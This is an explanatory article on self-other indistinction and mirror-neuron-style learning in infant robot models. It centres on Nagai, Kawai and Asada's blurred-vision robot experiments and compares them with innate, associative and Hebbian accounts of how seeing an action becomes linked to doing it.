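# Self-other indistinction and mirror-neuron-style learning in infant robot models

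## The claim, and the rival accounts of how seeing an action is linked to doing it

Self-other indistinction is an early state of a learner in which it represents its own movements and another's as the same thing. Several robot models of infancy start from this state. They come from developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn roughly as infants do, so that researchers can test theories of infancy on machines they can alter and rerun. Around 2011 Yukie Nagai, Yuji Kawai and Minoru Asada, then at Osaka University, proposed that the confusion is useful. A robot that cannot tell its own arm from a person's will connect the sight of either one to the same motor command. Later its vision sharpens and it begins to represent the two arms as different, which is self-other separation, but the sight of the person's arm remains connected to a command. This learned link between seeing another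 perform an action and one's own motor command for it is the self-other mapping. Nagai later argued that imitation and helping grow out of this mapping.

The proposal raises the questions of how the mapping forms and whether having it makes an agent care about anyone else. Both questions come from research on mirror neurons and predate the robot models.

### Mirror neurons and the correspondence problem

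In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues reported that some cells in the brains of macaque monkeys fired both when the monkey performed an action, such as grasping, and when it sat still and watched somebody else do it. The cells were in area F5 of the ventral premotor cortex, a region that helps to prepare movements. They were named mirror neurons four years later. Even in F5, they make up only 10–20% of the cells, according to *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system* (Pineda, 2008).

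Mirror neurons match actions done to actions seen more loosely than their name suggests. Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Mirror neurons*, describe "strictly congruent" cells, which fire when the monkey performs an action and when it sees the same action, such as a grip between finger and thumb. "Broadly congruent" cells fire when the monkey uses that grip and when it sees a similar one, such as a grip with the whole hand. "Logically related" cells respond to seen and performed actions that do not resemble each other. One may fire when an experimenter puts food down in front of the monkey and again when the monkey picks the food up to eat it. Any theory of where mirror neurons come from has to explain these cells as well.

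In humans the evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers can record from single cells only in unusual circumstances. One method uses a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make a muscle twitch. The twitch in the index finger muscle is larger when the person is watching an index finger move than when they are watching a little finger move. Other groups have used brain scanners to find premotor and parietal regions that are active both when people act and when they watch, but a region can be active in both cases even if no single cell is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the direct evidence comes from recordings that Roy Mukamel and colleagues made in neurosurgical patients and published in 2010. Cook and colleagues are more cautious, writing that this single study "purports" to offer direct evidence.

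Neuroscientists call the brain regions with such responses the mirror neuron system. The robot papers use the same phrase for any network that has the self-other mapping, so a report that a robot "acquired the mirror neuron system" describes connection strengths in a program and is not evidence about brains.

Mirror neurons became famous, and Cook and colleagues list the many roles researchers credited them with, from imitation, language and empathy to cigarette addiction and obesity. A backlash followed, and Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure distorted the science of mirror neurons* (2024) describes how the topic then fell out of scientific discussion. According to the encyclopedia, researchers still debate the narrower question of how a cell comes to match a seen action with a performed one.

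The correspondence problem makes the question hard. An infant can move her own arm and feel where it is, but she perceives another person's arm only as a moving shape. Marcel Brass and Cecilia Heyes, whom Pineda quotes, ask how an observer's motor system can "know" which muscles to use when the observer sees only the outward result of muscle activity. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* illustrates the difficulty by contrasting hands with tongues. Infants can look at their own hands and compare them with another person's, but they can't do this with their tongues. A newborn has never seen her own face and knows its position only through proprioception, the sense of where the body's parts are.

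### Motor babbling and Hebbian learning

Most of the accounts below start from motor babbling and Hebbian learning. In motor babbling, a learner makes movements without a goal and observes what follows. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together.

A baby lying on her back in a cot flings an arm up for no particular reason, and the motor neurons that raise the arm fire. A moment later her hand passes through her field of view, and visual neurons that respond to a rising hand fire too. Their signal reaches many motor neurons. It strengthens their connections to the arm-raising neurons, which are active when it arrives, and weakens those to inactive neurons, such as the ones for kicking. After many repetitions, the sight of a rising hand is enough to excite the arm-raising neurons, whether or not she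 has moved. If her father's hand then rises over the side of the cot and excites the same visual neurons as her own hand did, it will also excite her arm-raising neurons, giving her the beginnings of a self-other mapping.

Doing an action can be linked to hearing it as well as seeing it. In support of a learning account, *Programmed to learn?* (Del Giudice, Manera and Keysers, 2009) cites a study in which adults who had never played the piano showed no premotor response to piano music, but did after five one-hour lessons.

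A weak point in the cot example is the assumption that the father's hand excites the same visual neurons as the infant's own. His hand is larger, comes from another direction and moves at its own time, so it is not obvious why it would. Much of the disagreement between the accounts concerns this step.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Nagai and her colleagues present three claims as a single account, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

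The first account is that infants link seeing an action to doing it because they initially don't distinguish themselves from others. Nagai (2012) states this claim on a single page in *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System*. Young infants' vision is poor in both space and time, which hides the differences in body position and delay between their own movements and other people's. During motor babbling, they therefore associate the movement they see, without distinguishing whose it is, with the motor command that accompanies it. This claim would fail if infants distinguished themselves from others from the start, or if they were confused at first but formed the link in some other way.

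The second claim is that the mapping survives self-other separation. This does not follow from the first claim, because a learner that discovers that the two arms are different things might well drop the connection between its own command and the arm that does not respond to it. In the robots, the connection lasts because the designers built it in. *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2012) lists the preservation of the early connections among its assumptions and includes it in the learning rule. The robot shows that a learner can have both separation and mapping, but it cannot show that infants keep the connection.

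If the link between seeing an action and doing it persists, something must stop the observer from copying every action it sees. Pineda calls this the control problem, usually shortened to "Why don't we imitate all the time?" Recordings from monkeys may offer part of an answer. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) recorded from 64 neurons in F5 that send signals to the spinal cord. About half changed their activity while the monkey watched an experimenter grasp an object. Seventeen of the 64 fired when the monkey grasped and went completely silent when it watched, and the team speculates that this silence helps to hold back the monkey's own movement. The same cells can therefore respond to both the monkey's own actions and another's, but in different ways. The recordings came from two adult monkeys, however,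 and do not show how this arrangement developed.

According to the third claim, the mapping gives rise to imitation, to helping and, in the wider literature, to empathy. The version in Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, runs through prediction. A predictor is the part of a model that estimates the next sensory and motor signals from the current ones. Prediction error is the difference between the signal that arrives and the signal the predictor expected, which Nagai writes as

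e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1),

where s is the actual sensory signal and ŝ the predicted one. A learner can reduce the error by improving its predictor. It can also reduce it by acting, so as to make the predicted signal come true. When an infant watches a person reach for something and fail, the expected outcome does not arrive and the error grows. Because of the mapping, the predictor also supplies a motor command that would bring the outcome about. The infant carries it out, and to an onlooker this is help, although on Nagai's account the infant has no intention to help.

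This is in tension with the second claim. In the 2019 paper, the early robot acts on another's failure because it does not yet differentiate self from other, so it reduces error regardless of who was acting. Helping therefore results from the indistinction itself. A learner that has already separated self from other must retain both the connection between sight and command and the tendency to reduce errors in others' actions, and the connection does not guarantee the tendency.

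Nagai's robot results concern actions, so they don't show that shared motor representations are a foundation for empathy. That suggestion comes from the neuroscientists whose proposals Pineda reviews, and it needs separate evidence.

### An inborn common code

The developmental psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore hold that infants do not have to learn the correspondence between seeing an action and doing it. In their theory, active intermodal mapping, an infant codes what she sees and what she feels in one "supramodal" format, which belongs to no single sense. As *The Peer Model Advantage in Infants' Imitation of Familiar Gestures* describes the theory, infants do this from birth, which lets them detect that an act they see is equivalent to one of their own. The mapping is "active" because the infant tries a movement, feels the result and compares it with what she saw.

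The theory predicts that newborns can match actions without practice, including actions of parts of their own body they have never seen. The main evidence is Meltzoff and Moore's reports that newborns copied an adult's tongue movements and mouth opening, but other researchers dispute these reports.

A related view, which Cook and colleagues call the genetic account and reject, is that natural selection favored an inherited tendency to develop mirror neurons. According to this account, ancestors of monkeys and humans with a stronger tendency understood others' actions better and so left more offspring. Experience may help the cells mature, on this view, but does not determine which observed action is matched to which performed action. In one version, by Vittorio Gallese and colleagues, links form before birth between motor regions and regions that will later become visual.

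It is hard to say exactly what the genes would specify. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that wiring a neuron for a seen grasp to a neuron for a performed grasp would require innate representations of other people's actions, and that human hands can perform many different actions. Still, they grant that an ability so useful for survival might be expected to become innate to some degree.

### Correlated experience

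Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, takes the opposite view. In her theory of associative sequence learning, mirror neurons come from the same general learning process that makes a dog salivate at a bell. Natural selection shaped that process, but not in order to produce mirror neurons. An infant who often sees and does the same action at about the same time learns to connect the two. She can get this experience by watching her own hands, seeing herself in a mirror, or moving in time with other people. Most usefully, adults imitate her. When a baby frowns and her mother frowns back, the baby sees a frown while her own motor command for frowning is active, so she can connect the two without seeing her own face. De Klerk, Lamy‐Yang and Southgate (2018) took up this idea in *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, measuring how much mothers imitated the facial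 expressions of their 4-month-olds.

Cook and colleagues say this learning requires both contiguity, meaning that seeing and doing happen close together in time, and contingency, meaning that one predicts the other. Contiguity alone would link actions to unrelated sights, because babies see many things while they move. The invented counts below cover 100 moments in a baby's day. Her motor command to raise an arm is active in 20 and inactive in 80.

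| What the baby sees | In the 20 moments with the command active | In the 80 moments with it inactive | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own arm going up | 18 (90%) | 0 (0%) | +0.90 |
| The arm of a parent who copies her | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | +0.50 |
| The arm of a parent who waves regardless | 12 (60%) | 48 (60%) | 0 |

The copying parent and the waving parent each raise an arm during 12 of the baby's own arm-raisings. A learner that only counted coincidences would form equally strong links in both cases. But the waving parent's arm goes up just as often when the baby is doing nothing, so her command carries no information about it, and an associative learner should form no link. What counts is the difference

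P(sight | command active) − P(sight | command inactive),

and this has to be above zero.

Heyes's account therefore ties the mapping closely to experience. Infants whom adults imitate more should have stronger mappings for the imitated actions. Training that pairs the sight of one action with the performance of another should weaken a mapping or even reverse it. The stimulus does not have to be a matching action, or an action at all. *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes* applies this point to tools, arbitrary shapes and the sounds of actions. The "logically related" neurons in monkeys fit the same pattern, since a monkey regularly sees food put down just before it picks the food up. Heyes told BrainFacts, a neuroscience news site, that on this view "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" and just as easy to stop them from working as such.

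Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014), replying to Cook and colleagues, give evolution a larger role. They argue from comparisons between species, recordings of brain waves and infant development that adaptive psychological mechanisms and the lower-level biological mechanisms that support them most likely drove the evolution of mirror neurons together. One can accept this argument and still hold that learning is part of the explanation, though not all of it.

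### Watching oneself, with some help from evolution

In 2004, the neuroscientists Christian Keysers and David Perrett proposed the Hebbian account, which is closely related to Heyes's theory. The baby in the cot illustrates it. Del Giudice and colleagues reduce the account to three assumptions: the relevant temporal, parietal and premotor areas are already anatomically connected, the synapses in those connections are Hebbian, and the infant watches and listens to herself act.

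The Hebbian account differs from Heyes's in describing synapses instead of the laws of conditioning, and in attributing learning mainly to self-observation. The two accounts treat contingency similarly. In the Hebbian account, a visual signal that arrives at a silent motor neuron weakens the connection. Suppose that every coincidence in the table adds 1 to a connection and every sight with the command inactive subtracts a quarter. The baby's own arm then scores 18, the copying parent's arm 12 − 2 = 10, and the waving parent's 12 − 12 = 0. The quarter was chosen to suit these counts. With a much smaller penalty, the waving parent's arm would gain a false connection, so how well a Hebbian learner ignores chance coincidences depends on how strongly it unlearns.

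If infants learn the mapping by observing themselves, it should appear first for actions they can see or hear themselves perform, and it should follow their own motor development. Infants begin to reach and grasp at about 3 months, but they recognize other people's grasping poorly until about 5 months and improve clearly between 6 and 9 months. This timing fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, since many abilities improve in those months. Del Giudice and colleagues also expect a child who is blind from birth to develop a mirror neuron system, based mainly on sound.

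They also ask why this learning succeeds so reliably, when a baby could spend her waking hours looking at the ceiling. They propose that evolution shaped the infant's behaviour so that she often has the experiences she needs to learn from, rather than wiring the neurons in advance. They call this process experiential canalization. Their model case is ducklings, which learn to prefer the calls of their own species by hearing themselves. Ducklings hatched in incubators show this preference although they have never heard a mother, which looks like evidence of an innate template, but the preference fails to appear if experimenters keep them from hearing their own calls.

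Human infants, on this proposal, do something similar with their hands. They like looking at hands and at events that follow exactly from their own movements, so they attend mostly to their own hands. Their spontaneous movements come in cycles, at a rhythm that may be suited to strengthening synapses. While they watch themselves grasp, their brain waves over mirror areas synchronise in the theta band, a slow rhythm that also favours Hebbian learning. If the proposal is right, infants should attend to their own hands early and turn to other people's hands only gradually. Researchers could also test whether infants with a nerve injury that prevents them from grasping are late to understand other people's grasping. The three researchers who proposed the hypothesis call it speculative and concede that its evolutionary part is difficult to test directly. It is useful in the dispute over origins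 because it shows how a trait can depend wholly on learning and still be an adaptation.

### Does blurred vision bridge the two sides?

All the accounts that rely on watching oneself have to assume that another person's hand excites the visual neurons that learned from seeing one's own. This is a large assumption, since many mirror neurons in monkeys respond to an action only from a particular viewpoint, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. Blurred vision is an answer to this problem, because the two hands look alike to a learner that sees badly enough.

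In the table, an associative learner gains nothing from the parent who waves regardless of what the baby does. But a baby who cannot tell her own arm from the parent's registers only that an arm goes up. This happens in at least 18 of the 20 moments when her command is active (at least 90%) and in 48 of the other 80 (60%). The difference is now positive because of her own arm, and the parent's arm becomes connected to her command without ever having followed her movements. Kawai and colleagues used nearly this setup. Their robot and the experimenter each chose at random among six arm gestures, so the person was not imitating the robot. To explain how a baby links her command to somebody else's action, Heyes's account requires a responsive partner, while Nagai's requires only a partner who makes the same kinds of movement.

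Nagai concludes that the model "bridges the gap" between Meltzoff and Moore on one side and Heyes on the other, because it learns the correspondence after birth while making use of the similarity between self and other. This is fair up to a point, but the model is closer to Heyes's account. Meltzoff and Moore hold that the equivalence is present at birth, in a code that joins sight and feeling. In Nagai's model, the similarity is a property of coarse images, and the connection to a motor command still has to be learned. If newborns really do copy tongue movements, that is as much a problem for Nagai as for Heyes, and perhaps a bigger one, because blurred vision can make two movements look alike only if the infant can see both, and infants can't see their own tongues. Kawai and colleagues' robot relied on vision alone and moved only its arms. To explain facial imitation, the model would need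 either a parent who imitates the infant, as in Heyes's account, or the inborn code that Meltzoff and Moore propose.

In *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011) of the Osaka group object in turn that Heyes's associative sequence learning cannot discriminate self from others because its sensory representations are too simple. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that represents "hand opening" as one unit regardless of whose hand it is, since such a model assumes what it ought to explain. It does not count against associative learning in general, because their robot's learning rule is also associative, combined with a more realistic model of vision.

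### Sharing a state, feeling concern and wanting to help

These accounts all explain how an observer might come to share something with the person observed, but none explains by itself why the observer would care what happens to that person. In everyday use, "empathy" tends to cover several things, including these two, without distinguishing them.

A toddler who sees another child fall and cry may start to cry too. This is emotional contagion, taking on another's emotion without necessarily knowing that it is the other's. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* discusses models in which mimicry of the body triggers the contagion, and a self-other mapping could supply the first step in such models. But a child who has caught another's distress may run to his own mother. Empathic concern is feeling for another in need, with the other's welfare as its object, so it requires some self-other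 separation.

Other-directed motivation is a drive whose goal is another's welfare, rather than one's own comfort or a smaller prediction error. One can detect it by offering an easier alternative to helping. A child who only wants to stop feeling bad can leave the room, but leaving does nothing for a child who wants the other child to be comforted. Similarly, a robot that acts to reduce its prediction error could in principle do so by looking elsewhere. Nagai's 2019 paper openly attributes early helping to "non-social motivation". Of two existing explanations of why infants help, it favors the one in which the infant takes over another's goal as if it were the infant's own, over the one in which the infant shares the other's feelings and tries to please.

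A designer who wants more than this can build in affective coupling, where another agent's bodily need feeds into the agent's own need signal, so that the agent is in a worse state for as long as the other one is. This design requires no mapping between actions, and an agent can have an excellent mapping without the coupling.

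## Robots that learn the mapping through blurred vision

Before the Osaka robots, some developmental psychologists had suggested that infants' early limits, which they call maturational constraints, help them learn. Kawai and colleagues point out that this is hard to test because there are no mature infants for comparison. Researchers can, however, simulate both mature and immature learners on a computer. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman used neural networks to argue that a small memory helps a beginner learn language. In 2003, Dominguez and Jacobs argued that immature vision helps with binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that gives an impression of depth. In 2006, Nagai and colleagues reported that a robot learned joint attention, which is looking where another person looks, better when its vision improved in step with its learning.

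In the Osaka model, blurred vision helps the robot learn by making it confuse its own arm with a person's, whereas a small memory can help by making the task simpler.

The 2012 experiment used M3-Neony, an infant-like robot with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and a camera in each eye. The robot faced an experimenter, and both could make the same six gestures: waving the right arm, the left arm or both arms, either vertically or horizontally. The robot's program has a visual layer, which groups movements that look alike into clusters, and a motor layer, which holds one command for each gesture. The self-other mapping is the set of connections from clusters of the person's gestures to the robot's commands for the same gestures.

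### From a moving arm to a blurred pattern

The program begins with optical flow, which compares successive camera frames to work out how far and in which direction each point in the image moved. It represents each movement as an arrow with a length and an angle. This step discards shape and colour, which would easily distinguish a robot's arm from a person's, so the learner receives only movement.

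Next, the program sorts the arrows by direction into 12 bins, 30 degrees apart. It spreads each arrow over all the bins, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and then spreads the result over neighbouring positions and moments in the same way. The weight is always a Gaussian, or bell curve:

f = exp( −½ · [ (z − z′) / (Z − (Z − 1)ψ) ]² )

Here z − z′ is the distance between two directions, positions or moments. Z is the full range, which is 180 degrees for direction, the width or height of the image for position, and the number of frames T in the recording for time. The maturational clock ψ runs from 0 (immature) to 1 (mature). The width of the bell curve is Z − (Z − 1)ψ, so the blur narrows from the whole range at ψ = 0 to a single degree, pixel or frame at ψ = 1.

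Suppose the person waves 2 seconds after the robot does, a delay of 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Kawai and colleagues do not give a value for T, so the table uses 90 frames as an illustration. A movement has a weight of 1 at the moment it happens, and the weights in the table show how strongly it registers 2 or 3 seconds away.

| ψ | Width of the blur, in frames | Weight across 2 seconds | Weight across 3 seconds |
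|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 23.25 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At ψ = 0, the late wave registers almost as strongly at the time of the robot's own wave as when it actually happens, so the delay is hardly noticeable. By ψ = 0.75, the two waves are clearly separate.

Blurring position does the same for differences in place. If the range is the camera's full width of 640 pixels, a movement at one edge of the image still has a weight of 0.61 at the other edge when ψ = 0. This matters because the robot's head is fixed, so it sees only its arms when it moves, but it sees the person's whole upper body when he moves. The blur merges the movements of his head and torso with those of his arms.

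To shorten the description, the program divides the recording into four along each of time, width and height, and adds up the blurred movement in each of the 64 blocks. With 12 directions per block, every gesture becomes a list of 768 numbers. At ψ = 0, the lists for a robot's horizontal wave and a person's horizontal wave look much alike. At ψ = 1 they differ, and the person's numbers are smaller, which Kawai and colleagues attribute to the delay.

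### Clusters, connections and inheritance

The program then groups the lists into clusters using X-means, a method that sets the number of clusters automatically and adds one only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. As the robot sees more gestures, and more sharply, the clusters split. A cluster that held waves by both the robot and the person may divide into one for each, and in this model that division is self-other separation.

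While the clusters form, the program connects them to motor commands with a Hebbian rule:

new weight from cluster i to command j = old weight + α · β

The term β is 1 if the robot is executing command j and 0 otherwise. The term α is 1 for the cluster that contains the current sight and falls towards 0 for clusters that resemble it less, so similar clusters also learn a little. Neither term can be negative, so the rule never weakens a connection.

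When a cluster splits, the program gives each new cluster an average of the old clusters' weights, in which the old clusters it most resembles count most. Suppose a new cluster takes 90% of its weight from old cluster A and 10% from old cluster B, and their connections to a command are 70 and 10. The new cluster's connection to that command starts at 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64. This inheritance rule keeps a connection that formed during self-other indistinction in place after self-other separation.

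A simplified version of the model shows how these rules produce a mapping even when the person ignores the robot. In each trial, the robot and the person independently choose one of the six gestures at random, the robot sees both, and each pairing of a sight with a command adds 1 to the connection between them. Over 360 trials, the robot gives the command for a vertical right-arm wave about 60 times, and each of the person's gestures coincides with that command about 10 times.

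With sharp vision, the person's matching wave has its own cluster, which ends up with a weight of 10 to each of the six commands, so the robot can't use the weights to identify the matching command. With blurred vision, the robot's wave and the person's wave share a cluster. Its weight to the matching command is 60 + 10 = 70, and its weight to each of the others is still 10. When the cluster splits, the half that contains the person's wave keeps these weights. Nearly all of the matching command's advantage comes from the robot watching itself.

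The next table extends this to 720 trials and gives the final weights from the sight of the person's gesture for different points at which vision becomes sharp.

| Blurred trials | Sharp trials | Weight to the matching command | Weight to each other command | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 180 | 540 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 360 | 360 | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 540 | 180 | 110 | 20 | 5.5 |

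The connection to the matching command grows quickly during the blurred trials, but all six connections grow at the same slow rate during the sharp trials, which lowers the ratio of the matching connection to the others. A robot whose vision stayed blurred throughout would have the highest ratio, but it would never tell its own arm from the person's. A long blurred period followed by a short sharp one is therefore the best schedule for getting both a high ratio and the ability to tell the two arms apart.

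### Slow at first, then fast

In the actual experiment, the team first recorded 120 sets of visual data, and the program learned from these offline. The person replied with a randomly chosen gesture 2 to 3 seconds after the robot moved. The team compared three kinds of schedule for ψ and ran twenty trials of each version.

In the self-triggered schedule, ψ rose from 0 to 1 in 21 stages. It moved up a stage whenever the number of clusters had stayed the same for n learning steps, with n set to 2, 5, 10 or 20. In the time-dependent schedules, ψ was set to √t, t, t² or t³, where t is the share of the 300 learning steps completed so far. Halfway through, ψ was 0.71, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.13, respectively. The third condition had no development, with ψ at 1 from the start.

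All of the robots learned to connect their commands with the sight of their own gestures, which is easy because their arms always move as commanded. Only robots whose vision developed formed strong connections for the person's gestures, and the strength of these connections depended on the schedule. Kawai and colleagues measured the strength by dividing the average weight of the correct self-other connections by the average of all the other weights. By this measure, the t² and t³ schedules did better than √t and t. The self-triggered schedule did well when n was 5 or more, and the team reports that it produced a clearer mapping than the other conditions, and did so sooner.

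The successful schedules all rose slowly at first and quickly later. Kawai and colleagues explain that the robot needs enough time with immature vision to connect its commands with the person's movements. The simplified model suggests the quick rise at the end also helps, because it leaves less time for random pairings to dilute what the robot has learned.

The self-triggered schedule produces this shape without the designers specifying it. Early on, most sights are new, so new clusters keep appearing and ψ stays low. Later the clusters settle and ψ rises quickly. Earlier robots also adjusted their own development, but based on their success at one task, such as reaching. An infant learns many things at once, and a trigger tied to reaching may come at the wrong time for the rest. Counting clusters does not depend on the task. The team also expects the schedule to help if the robot acquires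 new gestures as it grows, since the unfamiliar sights would keep ψ low while the robot learned them, but the 2012 experiment did not test this. The designers must still choose n, and they conjecture that it works best when it is close to the number of gestures.

Recent work on image recognition also trains networks on blurred pictures before sharp ones, but with quite different timing, so schedules like these don't apply generally. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) uses 13 passes through the training images under strong blur, 27 under weaker blur and 160 with no blur, so 80% of the training uses sharp images. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) adds a progression from grey to colour and suggests that degraded early input "may serve as an adaptive scaffold" for later perception. The goal of this work is more robust object recognition.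 The networks have no body and no partner, so their results can support the general idea that immaturity helps learning, but they can't show that it produces a self-other mapping.

After training, Kawai and colleagues tested whether the mapping would activate commands the way mirror neurons fire. The robot and the experimenter each moved both hands vertically and then horizontally. The matching commands became active whether the robot watched itself or the experimenter. The demonstration covers one sequence of gestures, and the researchers tuned it by setting the threshold for counting a command as active and by making the comparison between sights much more tolerant than it had been during learning.

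### What carries the match

The 2012 experiment rules out Heyes's explanation for this robot's mapping. As with the waving parent in the earlier table, the person was no more likely to wave his right arm after the robot had done so than after any other gesture, so being imitated cannot have produced the mapping. The robot matched the two movements because they looked alike once the blur had hidden their differences.

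This makes the model similar to Keysers and Perrett's Hebbian account, with blur extending what the robot learns from watching itself to anyone who looks similar. But the designers created much of the resemblance between the robot and the person by giving both the same six gestures and restricting the input to movement. They also supplied the robot with six ready-made commands, so it never had to learn where one gesture ends and another begins. No one arranges this for an infant. Her first arm movements are jerky, and her parents spend little time making similar movements.

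The blur must also hide who is moving without hiding which movement it is. Nagai and colleagues write in their 2011 abstract that the early robot "interprets all observed actions as equivalent", but if this were literally true, the sight of any gesture would call up all six commands equally and there would be nothing to match. At ψ = 0, vertical and horizontal waves do begin to look alike, because an arrow that points straight up has a weight of 0.88 in the sideways bins and 0.61 in the downward bin. The model works because, at some level of blur, the six gestures still differ more from each other than the robot's version of a gesture differs from the person's. There might be no such level with sixty gestures, some of them differing only in the fingers, but Kawai and colleagues did not try a larger set.

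An earlier version of the model, described in Japanese by Kawai, Nagai and Asada (河合, 長井 and 浅田, 2011), shows the same thing more plainly. Their paper is *視覚の精緻化が導くミラーニューロンシステムの発達モデル* (roughly, "A developmental model of the mirror neuron system led by the refinement of vision"). Instead of a Gaussian blur, this version used coarse categories that became finer in three stages. At first, the robot treated the whole image as one patch and the whole recording as one moment, and it distinguished only four directions, so it represented each gesture with four numbers. The second stage used 64 numbers and the third 648. With a single patch, the robot can't record which side of the image a movement is on, so it can hardly tell a left-arm wave from a right-arm wave. The part of the mapping that distinguishes left from right must therefore have formed mostly at the second stage or later, when vision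 was only partly confused. Coarse categories and Gaussian blur both led to a mapping, which is some evidence for the general idea, although the same three researchers built both versions.

The Japanese paper also helps to show what indistinction adds, since a robot can imitate without it. In an earlier model by Kuniyoshi and colleagues, a robot first learned what its own movements looked like and then treated other people's movements as if they were its own. That robot had a mapping but could not tell itself from others, which 河合 and colleagues say a robot needs to do for social behaviour such as taking turns. Their own robot ends up with both the mapping and the ability to make this distinction. But a period of confusion may not be the only way to get both. A learner with two permanent channels, one blurred and one sharp, could use the blurred one to match movements and the sharp one to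 tell people apart. None of the Osaka experiments compares development with such a design.

The robot learns little about itself. After training, some clusters contain the robot's movements and others contain the person's, but the experimenters supply the labels "self" and "other". The clusters separate because the movements look different, and the robot does not use the fact that one set follows its commands. Nagai (2015), in *Emergence of Self Awareness in Robots Based on Predictive Learning*, gives this fact a larger role by presenting the self as perfectly predictable and other people as less predictable. In her 2019 account, Nagai justifies describing the 2012 model in terms of prediction by saying that associative learning also picks up regularities between movements and sensations. This interpretation is reasonable, but the 2012 algorithm never calculates a prediction error.

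### Does the mapping last?

The inheritance rule ensures that the mapping survives the moment of self-other separation. The 2012 experiment provides little evidence on whether it lasts through further learning, because learning stopped soon after vision matured. In the self-triggered schedule, learning ended n = 10 steps after ψ reached 1. The time-dependent schedules reached ψ = 1 only at the end. The robots had probably begun to separate the two arms some time before that, but they had no long period of fully sharp vision.

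In the simplified model, such a period would slowly erase the mapping. The robot with 540 blurred and 180 sharp trials ends with weights of 110 and 20. If it then practised for another 7,200 sharp trials with the same random partner, every weight would grow by 200, to 310 and 220, and the ratio would fall from 5.5 to 1.4. A rule that also weakened connections whenever the sight and the command did not coincide would erase the advantage faster. So the mapping lasts if learning slows after infancy, or if something keeps renewing it.

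Adults could renew the mapping by imitating the robot. In the Japanese version, the person copied the robot 30% of the time and chose movements at random the rest of the time. That robot learned for 350 steps, and its vision sharpened by a stage when it had seen 70 of the 120 recordings, and again at 105. If the program drew recordings at random, the robot would have reached its sharpest vision at around step 125 and kept learning for more than 200 steps after that. The mapping was still there at the end, when most clusters contained only the robot's movements or only the person's. The robot could use the mapping to imitate a person, reproducing two successive hand movements after a delay.

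But in this version, the result without development is puzzling. If the person copies the robot 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of six gestures, his gesture matches the robot's about 42% of the time, while each of the other five appears about 12% of the time. An associative learner should be able to use a difference that large, with or without blur. Yet the robot with sharp vision from the start showed no visible link to the person's gestures. Perhaps descriptions of 648 numbers split his gestures among so many clusters that each had too few pairings to learn from. Whatever the reason, this robot's failure is weak evidence against Heyes, whose theory predicts that the experience it received should have been enough. The random partner used in 2012 provides a cleaner comparison.

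### More variable timing

The group used a different robot in its follow-up, a short conference paper from November 2012 titled *The Role of Temporal Variance in Motions*. Baraglia, Nagai and colleagues asked whether it matters that human movements vary in their timing. They compared an electric robot with Affetto, a child-like robot with pneumatic actuators. Electric motors respond with almost the same delay every time, while pneumatic actuators, which run on compressed air, produce much less regular timing.

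In this experiment the person always imitated the robot, starting as soon as he saw it move. The team recorded 200 sets of data, trained the program on 100 and tested it on the other 100. The clock ψ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Both robots formed good connections between the person's gestures and their own commands, and Affetto's were stronger. Baraglia and colleagues think Affetto's were stronger because irregular timing makes the two movements overlap more often, so the program registers them as more similar. If so, irregular timing has much the same effect as temporal blurring, since both make the delay a less reliable sign of who is moving.

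The experiment supports the case for blurred vision less than it first appears to. The paper reports no condition with sharp vision from the start, and because the person always imitated the robot, being imitated could have produced the mapping without blur. This may explain why an evenly rising ψ worked well here, although with a random partner it had done worse than the schedules that started slowly. The two robots also differed in more than their timing, and the paper compares their connections in pictures without reporting a measure of strength.

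### Other routes to the same mapping

As of October 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have repeated the blurred-vision experiment. Researchers have cited the model and built alternatives, several of which get a robot to imitate without any period of blur.

In *View-Invariant Visuomotor Processing in Computational Mirror Neuron System for Humanoid*, Dawood and Loo (2016) object that Nagai's model deals only with hand movements. In their simulations, a small humanoid robot makes random movements in front of a mirror and connects its commands to its reflection. It then links each command to views of the same movement from other angles, so that it can recognize the movement when a partner performs it. The mirror solves the perspective problem that blur was meant to solve, and it works for the whole body. But most infants do not spend their first months in front of mirrors, so the model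 works better as a robot design than as a theory of how infants learn.

Nagai and Asada themselves took part in a later model that does without blur. Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, trained a simulated arm with a gripper to grasp and push an object on a table. The network turns the camera image into one set of numbers and the joint angles into another, and then mixes them:

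R = p · R(image) + (1 − p) · R(joints)

Each round of training uses a new random p between 0 and 1. The network has to use the mixture R to predict both the image and the joint angles at some other moment. When p is close to 1, R comes almost entirely from the image, so the network has to learn which joint angles go with which images.

No other agent appeared during this training. Afterwards, the team showed the network an image of another robot on the far side of the table, pulling the object towards itself. Depending on the visual cues, the network either pulled the object towards its own body, which copies the movement, or pushed it towards the far side, which copies the effect. A network can therefore learn a mapping from its own experience alone, without an initial stage of self-other confusion. It is less clear whether the network ever distinguishes self from other, since its task did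 not require it to.

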